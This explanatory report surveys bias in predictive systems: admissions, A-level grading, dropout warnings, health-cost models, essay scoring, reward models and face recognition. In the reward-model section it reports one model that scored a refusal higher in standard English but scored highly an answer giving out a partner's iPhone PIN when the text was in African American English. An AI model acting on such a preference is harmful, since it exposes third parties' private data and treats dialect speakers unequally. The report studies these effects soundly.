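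The case for including demographic data is stronger when the same fact means different things in different groups, as with the advanced science courses that some schools do not offer, because a model can then adjust for the difference. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues report in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) that models in one study predicted college grades substantially better when they took race into account, but that other studies have found no improvement. They also cite the 2020 study of online courses as evidence that demographic data made predictions substantially worse, but that study's accuracy figures do not support the claim.

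Baker and colleagues argue against using demographic variables to predict which students are at risk, mainly because staff can't act on them. If homelessness predicts dropping out slightly better than absence does, the model may give absence little weight, even though a school can do more about attendance than housing. The score may also fail to change when students get help. If a school helps black boys attend more regularly, their attendance records will improve, but the part of the score that depends on race will stay the same.

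Members of groups with a good record can be harmed too. A wealthy white student failing several courses may seem likely to graduate because similar students usually do. Broad categories add to the problem. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so a single number for the category will be inaccurate for many of them.

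Baker and colleagues also respond to the charge of colour-blindness, arguing that a teacher who sees race listed among the reasons for a high score may blame the student's culture and overlook what the school is doing. They would therefore reserve demographic data for checking whether a model works equally well for each group.

Deleting every variable that correlates with race or income would leave a model with little to predict from. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxies from mediating variables, through which disadvantage leads students to drop out. Their example of a proxy is the free cheese that the American government once gave to people in poverty. If every poor student receives it and nobody else does, it predicts dropping out only because poverty does. Absence is a mediating variable because poverty can cause it, and students who miss many classes are more likely to drop out whether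 or not they are poor.

A developer can look for this difference by comparing students within the same group. In the postcode example, group A students drop out at the same rate in the north and the south, so the postcode is only a proxy. Most real variables are less clear. For example, living far from campus might both stand in for ethnicity and make it harder to get to class.

The evidence does not show that either deleting or including the data always makes a model fair. A college should keep the data for testing whether or not the model uses them. It can then train the model with and without the data, as Yu and colleagues did, and see which students move on or off the list.

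### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, an admissions assessor at St George's in London, began writing a program to screen applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he wanted to save time and make selection more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates and wrote rules to imitate those choices. In a 1979 trial, the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it was screening every applicant.

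The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from applicants' surnames and places of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

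Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that the commission published its report in February 1988 and that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

Whether this counts as historical bias or label bias depends on what the program was supposed to predict. Its data accurately recorded the panel's decisions, but not who would make a good doctor, because the panel had marked people down for irrelevant reasons. Franglen wanted the program to imitate the panel. The school adopted it because its decisions matched the panel's at a high rate, which also meant that it had copied the panel's prejudice.

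Lowry and Macpherson noted that St George's had a better record than most other London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But St George's had written its discrimination down as rules that investigators could read. Similar treatment would have been harder to prove at a school that relied only on human selectors.

The commission wanted application forms to ask about racial origin so that schools could monitor their decisions. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, later found that applicants from ethnic minorities were still at a disadvantage, mainly because selectors judged ethnicity from surnames, though the disadvantage was smaller than in 1986. They recommended anonymous forms. A school could do both by collecting the data for audits while hiding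 names and ethnicity from the people or program making the selection.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-level exams decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote a formula to award grades instead. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula did not use the proposed grades. It used the school's results from 2017 to 2019, adjusted for the new students' earlier attainment, to estimate how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned those grades in rank order. A school that had rarely produced top grades would therefore get few of them in 2020, however good its best student was.

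About 39% of the formula's grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and 2.0 points at state comprehensives. After protests, the government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's.

This formula was hand-written rather than learned from data. Baker and Hawn use "algorithmic" only for models produced by automated training, but they note that the A-level case shows hand-written rules can discriminate too. The general definition of bias covers both the formula and the Dutch grant checks, because it concerns how a system treats people.

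Using past results also fits the narrower idea of historical bias. The results were real, but they partly reflected differences in what schools could offer, and the formula passed those differences on to students who had not yet sat the exam. A trained model might have done the same, because past results improve accuracy. Here officials chose the rule themselves, so people could read it and object to it.

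The formula also favoured independent schools through its treatment of small classes. Ofqual accepted teachers' proposed grades in very small classes, where past results were too few to be reliable, and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. Teachers' grades were generally more generous than the formula's, and small classes were more common in independent schools. Correcting every inequality in past results would not have removed this advantage, because it came from the design of the formula.

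### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates whether middle school students will graduate from high school on time. Twice a year, schools receive a list of students marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk. The system's inputs include test scores, disciplinary records, family income and race. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) criticised how the system treated students of colour.

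Wisconsin's early warning system for dropouts is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a student will not graduate on time, according to The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023). Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. If these are false positive rates, a difference in base rates could account for part of the gaps, but 42 points is very large. The Markup also reported that the labels may be harming teachers' impressions of students of colour.

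The state education department defended the system on PBS Wisconsin, saying that it uses the past to predict the future so that schools can change course and help students. Perdomo and colleagues' *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction* (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data and found that it sorted students accurately by risk. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the study could not rule out that the system had no benefit.

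A system can sort students accurately and still give many wrong warnings. Suppose 10% of all students, and 25% of those with a red label, fail to graduate on time. Three quarters of the red labels are then wrong, but the students who have them are still two and a half times as likely as the average student to need help.

In their evaluation, Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about students' schools, districts and communities. Race could still affect who gets help, because in segregated areas a student's community can be a proxy for race. But the state could give a school more tutors without putting a red label beside any student's name. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side similarly suggested that the state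 use its predictions to find ways of improving those schools.

### Language models and the opposite preference

Language models learn from what people have written about one another, including their prejudices. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested one effect of this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models pairs of texts, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English.

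When the researchers asked about black people directly, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training on human preferences had made the models more polite about race but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones don't necessarily repeat the old pattern. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked leading models of that year to decide which job applicants to interview. They varied the names on otherwise identical CVs to suggest race and sex. When given realistic details about the employer, the models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. Other audits from 2025 also found a preference for women, but at least one found that models gave lower scores to black men.

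The audits used names and the earlier study used dialect, so a model could favour a black-sounding name and still penalise African American English. The preferences for black and female applicants may come from later training meant to prevent discrimination, though the hiring results alone can't establish that. If so, they are not historical bias in the usual sense, but they are still bias under the definition used here, because a model that ranks identical CVs differently by race or sex treats the lower-ranked applicants unfairly, whichever group they belong to. An employer therefore can't tell from the history of discrimination which groups a model will favour, and has to test the model it intends to use.

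### Can an accurate prediction be biased?

A developer might argue that a model has done its job if it correctly predicts a higher dropout rate in group A. Changing the prediction would not improve anyone's schooling and could hide which students need help. Berendt partly agrees, since a program that classifies women as earning less than men may describe a biased world without being biased itself. But the program becomes biased if an employer uses it to propose lower pay for women.

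The same reasoning applies if the college turns away every applicant the model flags. In the worked example, it would reject 80 members of group A who would have stayed and 320 who would have dropped out. Only the 80 count as errors in any measure of accuracy, but the 320 may have a complaint too. Suppose they would have dropped out because their schools did not teach them enough maths, and tutoring would have kept a quarter of them. Then 80 of the "correct" rejections were of people who could have graduated.

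The college could reply that it did not cause the poor schooling and that students who leave early may be left with debts and no degree. This defence is reasonable if the college has no means of supporting those students, but much weaker if it could afford the tutoring and uses the prediction as a reason not to provide it.

If the college uses the same scores to decide who gets tutoring, members of group A get more help because of their past disadvantage. This is a much better use of the scores, but it can still be unfair to individuals. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite example of an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. The college's records correctly show that earlier international students usually completed their programmes, but they reveal very little about him. The model still scores him as likely to succeed, so no adviser contacts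 him.

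## Labels that mis-measure one group

A school wants to predict which students will fight. In each of two groups of 1,000 students, C and D, 100 students fought last year. Staff recorded 50 of the fighters in group C and 90 in group D, and recorded no one who had not fought. This is label bias, because the recorded labels are wrong more often for group C than for group D. If the records had been complete and group D had really fought more, the labels would have been accurate, though the difference between the groups might have reflected an injustice.

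Suppose one model learns to reproduce the records exactly, and another somehow identifies everyone who fought.

| Model | Measure | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | Share of recorded fighters it misses | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the records | Share of actual fighters it misses | 50% | 10% |
| Finds every fighter | Share of its flags that match a record | 50% | 90% |
| Finds every fighter | False positive rate, judged by the records | 50 of 950 = 5.3% | 10 of 910 = 1.1% |

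An auditor who has only the records can't calculate the second row. To that auditor, the model that copies the staff's mistakes looks perfect for both groups, while the model that is right about everyone seems to flag innocent students almost five times as often in group C as in group D.

Baker and Hawn define a model as biased if it performs substantially better or worse for one group. That definition gives the right answer here only if performance means agreement with what really happened rather than with the records, and in that case the records alone can't show that a model is unbiased. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition fits the case better because it depends on how people fare. If a record leads to suspension, students in group D are punished for conduct that students in group C often get away with. If a flag leads to counselling, students in group C are more likely to miss out on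 it.

More analysis of the same records would not help. For each group:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases recorded

Group C's recorded rate of 5% could come from a true rate of 10% with half the cases recorded, or from a true rate of 5% with all of them recorded. Group D's 9% is ambiguous in the same way. This ambiguity makes label bias harder to detect than underrepresentation, which an auditor can often spot by counting records.

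### Medical cost in place of medical need

Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used that prediction as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

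Among patients with the same risk score in one study, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The model that produced the scores had learned to predict health spending, which was lower for black patients because they had less access to care.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $7,000 because they struggle to get appointments. A model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank the second patient below a healthier person whose care costs $8,000, and comparing its predictions with the actual bills would reveal no error.

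Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs. They estimated that correcting the problem, which came from the choice of label, would raise the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Records and self-reports

The school example exaggerates a problem that Baker and Hawn describe. A model that predicts school violence may learn from biased labels if staff document and punish an act by a student of one race but overlook the same act by a student of another.

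Using the model can make such records worse. If the school sends staff to watch the students it flags, those staff will catch more fights in group D and have less time to notice fights in group C. Next year's records might include 95 of the fighters in group D and only 40 in group C. A new model trained on those records would learn a larger difference between the groups, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

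Asking students directly avoids the staff's prejudices but can introduce other errors. Baker and Hawn warn that students' answers about themselves may depend on confidence, on how people in their culture interpret the question, or on stereotype threat, the worry that they will confirm a stereotype about their group. Two students who understand algebra equally well may answer differently when asked whether they understand it.

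### Annotators' judgement

Developers often pay people, called annotators or coders, to label data after collecting it. Baker and Hawn cite a 2018 study by Okur and colleagues in which American coders systematically misread Turkish students' facial expressions when labelling their emotions. A detector trained on those labels would learn the same misreadings, and they would be counted as correct if the detector were scored against labels from the same coders.

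Prejudice, like unfamiliarity, can affect labels. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Sap and colleagues which found that, in data used to train filters for offensive language, tweets in African American English were more likely than others to be labelled offensive. People who don't speak the dialect often hear it as obscene, and such attitudes can influence labels more when the task is subjective.

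A student was either bored or not, so researchers can check a boredom label by asking the student. They can't check an offensiveness label this way, because whether a tweet is offensive depends partly on who is reading it. Annotators may disagree about a tweet even when they all understand it.

### Scoring essays and speech

Essay-scoring software usually learns from marks given by human raters, and researchers usually test it against more human marks. ETS, an American testing organisation, has compared its e-rater program with human raters several times, and has also developed SpeechRater, which scores spoken English. The table gives the main differences that Baker and Hawn report from these studies. The GRE is a test for admission to graduate school.

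| Program and year of study | Software gave higher scores than humans | Software gave lower scores than humans |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater, 2009 | Hispanic and Asian American 11th-grade students; Chinese and Korean students in a test of English as a foreign language; Chinese students in the GRE | |
| E-rater, 2012 (later version) | Chinese students | Arabic and Hindi speakers; African American students on some types of GRE essay |
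| E-rater, 2018 | | African American students on some types of GRE essay |
| SpeechRater, 2018 | Chinese students | German students |

The 2009 and 2012 studies found no notable difference between men and women. SpeechRater was least accurate for native speakers of German and Telugu. Low accuracy does not necessarily shift a group's scores in one direction, since a program can score some members far too high and others far too low.

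Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) report in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* that human raters and the e-rater software gave almost identical average scores to most groups on the GRE, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did. They found this puzzling because essays from Taiwan, where people speak the same language, showed no such difference. According to the Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that the software scored highly, while human raters could easily tell that the essays were off-topic. The outlet also reports that e-rater inflated scores for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, so the pattern varied between tests.

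Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that e-rater added up weighted features of the essay, while human raters seemed to follow conditional rules. Suppose an essay deserves 5 for organisation, 5 for vocabulary and 1 for relevance. Adding these scores with a weight of one third each gives 3.7, but a rater who never gives an off-topic essay more than 2 will give it 2.

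In that example the human is probably right. But that is a judgement about the essay, and the difference in scores alone would not have justified it. For any group:

machine score − human score = (machine score − deserved score) − (human score − deserved score)

If software scores a group 0.3 points below human raters on average, the software may be too harsh or the raters too generous. If the average scores match, both may be too harsh by the same amount, which could easily happen when the software has learned from prejudiced marks. Ramineni and Williamson therefore asked whether the gaps came from faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both. They offered hypotheses but did not settle the question.

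Comparing the human marks of different groups doesn't settle whether raters were biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that differences in marks may reflect unequal schooling for black students in the United States as well as bias among raters. To separate the two, researchers would need other evidence, such as marks from raters trained to ignore dialect, or students' later results in writing courses.

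Some errors begin in the software's inputs. Baker and Hawn cite a study of a common measure of how advanced a writer's vocabulary is. The measure often rated Arabic-speaking learners below Chinese-speaking learners of similar proficiency. Developers often base it on word lists better suited to native speakers.

ETS limited the effect of these differences on GRE results by using e-rater as a check. The human score counted unless the two scores differed by more than a set amount. Bridgeman and colleagues preferred this to averaging the two scores, which would add 0.2 points to a group's final results if e-rater scored that group 0.4 points too high. According to Ramineni and Williamson, the check prevented the differences from harming test-takers' scores. But it relies on human raters judging better than e-rater, so it offers little protection if the human raters are biased.

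### Language models as graders

General-purpose language models can grade essays without special training, and they do not always favour the same groups as older software. In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The model used the same six-point scale and scoring guide as the human raters but saw no marked examples, according to The Hechinger Report. Its average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the humans. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, black and Hispanic students but 1.1 for Asian Americans, who averaged 4.3 from the humans and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

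The researchers did not know why. One possibility is that GPT-4o tended not to give high marks. It gave three 6s, while the human raters gave 732. Asian American students had the highest average, so a grader that marked down all the best essays would lower their average more than other groups', even if it treated essays of equal quality alike. Comparing only essays with the same human mark would help to test this.

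Gayed (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, was further trained on 480 essays with human marks. The model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages, which ETS had sorted into low, medium and high bands.

Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. Among the essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model rated 51% of the European group's as medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

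This could still reflect real differences in quality, because each band covers a range of marks. Human raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays may have been closer to the top of the medium band. Gayed could not check this because the public data include only the bands. Alternatively, the model may give higher scores for features of European speakers' writing that the scoring guide does not reward, which would be bias.

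Differences in how many of the 480 essays each group wrote do not explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below average for their band and Spanish speakers above average. These counts do not show what Gemma had learned from the much larger amount of text it saw in pretraining.

A label can be based on something other than the text given to the model. In the study's two largest disagreements, human raters had put essays by French speakers in the low band, but the model scored them 4.0 and 4.5. Both texts read well but break off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen a longer version or had another reason for the low mark that isn't apparent from the stored text.

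A grader might also respond to who it thinks the writer is. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 student essays. The model could to some extent tell whether a writer was a native English speaker. It made larger scoring errors for non-native writers when it correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising them may not have caused the errors, since essays with many signs of another language may be both easier to identify and harder to score. Giving the model the same essay with different stated backgrounds would be a better test.

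*Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English language assessments, reports that programs built for scoring typically differed little from human raters overall, while recent language models, which were not designed for scoring, differed more. A school that replaces its scoring software with a chatbot therefore can't assume that the old program's test results apply to the chatbot.

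### Preference labels in language models

Annotators also produce labels when they choose between a language model's answers during tuning. In a common version, the reward model that learns from these choices gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but one is in standard American English and the other in African American English, and annotators pick the standard one 70% of the time. The reward model fits these labels best if it scores the standard answer 0.85 higher. Tuning then makes the language model more likely to answer in standard American English. Because the reward model accurately predicts the annotators' choices, testing it against those choices would not reveal a problem.

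Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for such effects. They took 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules to rewrite the questions and answers in African American English. All 17 models matched the original preferences less often after the rewrite, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher in African American English.

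The models also scored the rewritten answers lower in general, and gave higher scores to standard English replies even when the question was in African American English. Mire and colleagues found more mixed results with pairs of human-written texts. Nine models favoured African American English, six favoured standard English and two had no significant preference. Some of the effect may come from the artificial rewriting. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets, and reward models normally judge answers to questions.

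The results also do not show that prejudiced annotators were responsible. Mire and colleagues think part of the drop in accuracy could come from how little African American English the preference data contain, which would make that part a problem of underrepresentation.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a follow-up, found weaker and less consistent preferences. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems, with the same correct answers, in both dialects. Eight had a significant preference for one dialect, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for problems about logic and planning. One model's preference reversed after further training.

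Much of the disadvantage seems to arise before anyone collects preference labels. Yang also tested nine base models, which have only been through pretraining. African American English was harder for all nine to predict, with an average penalty 0.56 higher on the logarithmic scale described in the first section. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models' own predictions, without a reward model. Even after a passage in African American English, a standard English continuation was more predictable to all six. Results varied more when the models had to choose between continuations. Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked African American English 63.4% of the time.

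It isn't clear that a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. The harm is clearer when a reward model is worse at recognising a safe answer.

### Choosing a better target

Baker and Hawn suggest that when labels are biased, the best option may be to predict something else that is less affected by the bias. The projected rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the medical case shows how much the choice of target can matter, although it is an estimate, not a trial result.

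A replacement label needs checking too. A health system that replaced cost with the number of recorded diagnoses would still underestimate illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Blood test results depend less on how much a health system spends on someone, but they exist only for people who have been tested. A school could replace its disciplinary records with an anonymous survey of students who had been attacked, but those students might be prejudiced about whom they name.

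### Choosing annotators and keeping their disagreements

Annotators who belong to the group can correct mistakes that come from unfamiliarity. Turkish coders would probably read Turkish students' faces better than American coders did, and people who speak a dialect are more likely to know whether a word in it is an insult or a greeting. But for most preference data, developers publish little about who the annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether speakers of a dialect took part.

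Recruiting a few annotators from the group may change very little if a majority vote decides each label. Suppose 10% of annotators speak African American English, and five annotators chosen at random label each tweet. About 41% of tweets will have at least one annotator who speaks the dialect, but fewer than 1% will have a majority who do. Sending tweets in the dialect to annotators who speak it would be more effective.

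Adding annotators reduces random mistakes but not a prejudice they share. If every rater marks a group 0.3 points too low, the average of 100 raters will also be 0.3 points too low. For the TOEFL essays, ETS averaged the raters' scores when they were within a point of each other and added another rater when they weren't. The average helps decide a test-taker's result, but it hides any pattern in who disagreed.

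Developers can keep every annotator's rating, along with relevant facts about the annotator, rather than combining the ratings into one label. Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, and the two who don't are the only ones who speak its dialect. A majority vote would label the tweet offensive, and an average would score it as 60% offensive. Only the separate ratings, stored with each annotator's dialect, show that the disagreement follows dialect. Developers still have to decide whose judgement should count, but they can make that decision openly.

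### Removing the group effect

Baker and Hawn propose two remedies for a biased input variable that acts as a proxy for group membership. Developers can delete it or, if it still helps prediction within groups, remove the part that group membership explains. The simplest way is to subtract each group's average from its members' values.

Suppose the school uses last year's fighting records as an input to a dropout model, with 1 for a recorded fight and 0 for none. The averages are 0.05 in group C and 0.09 in group D. Subtracting each group's average gives students with a recorded fight a value of 0.95 in group C and 0.91 in group D, and gives everyone else −0.05 in group C and −0.09 in group D. Both groups now average zero, so the variable no longer makes group D look worse overall. But the 50 fighters in group C whom staff overlooked still have the same value as the 900 students who never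 fought. Subtraction also relies on the assumption that the groups fought equally often, and would hide a true difference if group D had fought more.

The school could test that assumption by placing independent observers at random times and comparing their notes with the staff's records. If, over several years, the observers saw 200 fighters from each group, and staff had recorded 100 of those in group C and 180 of those in group D, the school could estimate that staff record 50% of fighters in group C, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and 90% in group D. Dividing each group's recorded rate by its share gives 10% for both groups, provided that the observers do not share the staff's prejudices. This corrects the groups' totals, but the school still would not know which students had fought without being recorded.

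## Choices developers make when they test and select models

Developers usually train several models, compare them on data held back from training and keep the one that scores best. The choice of test data therefore affects which model people use. Suppose a college wants to predict which students will drop out, and it tests its models only on full-time students. It could choose a model that misses most of the part-time students who drop out, and the test results would not show the problem.

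In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an early version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain that evaluation bias can come from choosing test data with too few of the people who will use the system, or a performance measure that doesn't suit the planned use. Developers also set thresholds, decide which groups to report results for, and choose a rule for selecting the final model. Any of these choices can hide a gap between groups or lead developers to keep a model with a larger gap.

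### Who is in the test data

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) studied commercial software that classifies a face as male or female. They first examined two public benchmarks, standard collections of test data that let developers compare systems. NIST had released one, IJB-A, as a geographically diverse collection, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In the other, Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

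They then built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In spring 2017 the researchers used these photographs to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
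|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone in the new benchmark | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| *Estimate for IJB-A's mix of people* | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The last row is a calculation that multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of IJB-A and adds the results. For Microsoft, this is 0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0, or 2.2%. The real error rate on IJB-A might be higher, because its photographs are less carefully posed. But the calculation shows the effect of changing only the mix of people, which lowers Microsoft's error rate by almost two thirds.

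The test population can also change which product appears most accurate. Microsoft's was the most accurate of the three for lighter-skinned men, and Face++'s was the most accurate for darker-skinned men. A buyer who tested only on the first group and a buyer who tested only on the second could reasonably choose different products, and neither would learn how often their choice failed for darker-skinned women.

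Differences between the countries' photographs could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and of high quality and whose parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. In this group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the result doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. The companies had disclosed nothing about that data.

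### Face recognition since 2018

Those products are now old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its results for black women by balancing its data. Later evidence comes mostly from a different task, face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The software can wrongly match two different people or miss a true match.

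The overall accuracy of face recognition has risen quickly. Companies submit systems to NIST, which tests them on large collections of photographs that the companies can't see. On 30 March 2026 the best system at comparing police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

Gaps in false match rates remain large. Among the ten most accurate systems in NIST's March 2025 results, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The most accurate system's rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000).

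The ratio of 358 compares the two groups that differ most, and estimates for small groups are noisy. Wrong names on some countries' visa photographs could also inflate the ratio. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But the Federation also cites some evidence that gaps grow as photographs get worse, and NIST's photographs are much better than most security footage.

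Better accuracy does not necessarily reduce these ratios. If one group's error rate falls from 4% to 2% and another's falls from 2% to 1%, both groups benefit, but the first group's rate is still twice the second's. The Federation followed eight companies through several versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their ratios for region, sex and age, while Sensetime's grew. Since all eight were among the most accurate suppliers, a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this difference.

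### Where to set the threshold

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the agency sets a separate threshold for each system so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. This makes systems comparable, but a single threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. Police searches in the United Kingdom show how much the choice of threshold matters.

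British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces, and staff can set a threshold below which it lists nobody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The table shows how often searches returned a wrong face for people who were not in the database, and how often they found the right face for people who were.

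| Person in the search photograph | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.8 | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.9 | Right face found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the rate of wrong results was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. Raising the threshold removed these errors from the test, but the software then missed more true matches for black people than for others. A wrong result can bring suspicion on an innocent person whose picture is in the database, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

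Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures include wrong matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost.

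The fall was much larger than the laboratory's test would have predicted. In that test, the software still found the right face in 92% of searches at the higher threshold. One likely reason for the difference is that the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well posed, whereas police often search with images from security cameras. The laboratory warned that similarity scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

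The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right face in over 99% of searches when that face is in the database, but is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". Officers must check every result and look for other evidence. The Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the supplier had already replaced the tested version's face-finding method in a later release. The results therefore describe the software British police were using rather than the best software available.

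### Choosing which errors to equalise

A college that buys an early-warning system usually can't change the model, but it can adjust the predictions afterwards. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods of doing this on their replica of the Ontario college's system. They kept 42,138 of the 168,550 student records for the final test. They call a prediction of success "positive", so their false positives are students the system should have flagged but didn't. These students would be false negatives if a flag were the positive prediction.

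One method changes selected predictions until a chosen measure is nearly equal between groups. For gender, the method targeted errors among students who went on to succeed. The table shows the results before and after the adjustment.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Unsuccessful students missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |
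| All students flagged | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

The gap in false positive rates almost disappeared because the system had nearly stopped flagging anyone. A college that monitored only that gap would see an improvement, but its advisers would never hear about most of the students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", where the dashboard figures improve but the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

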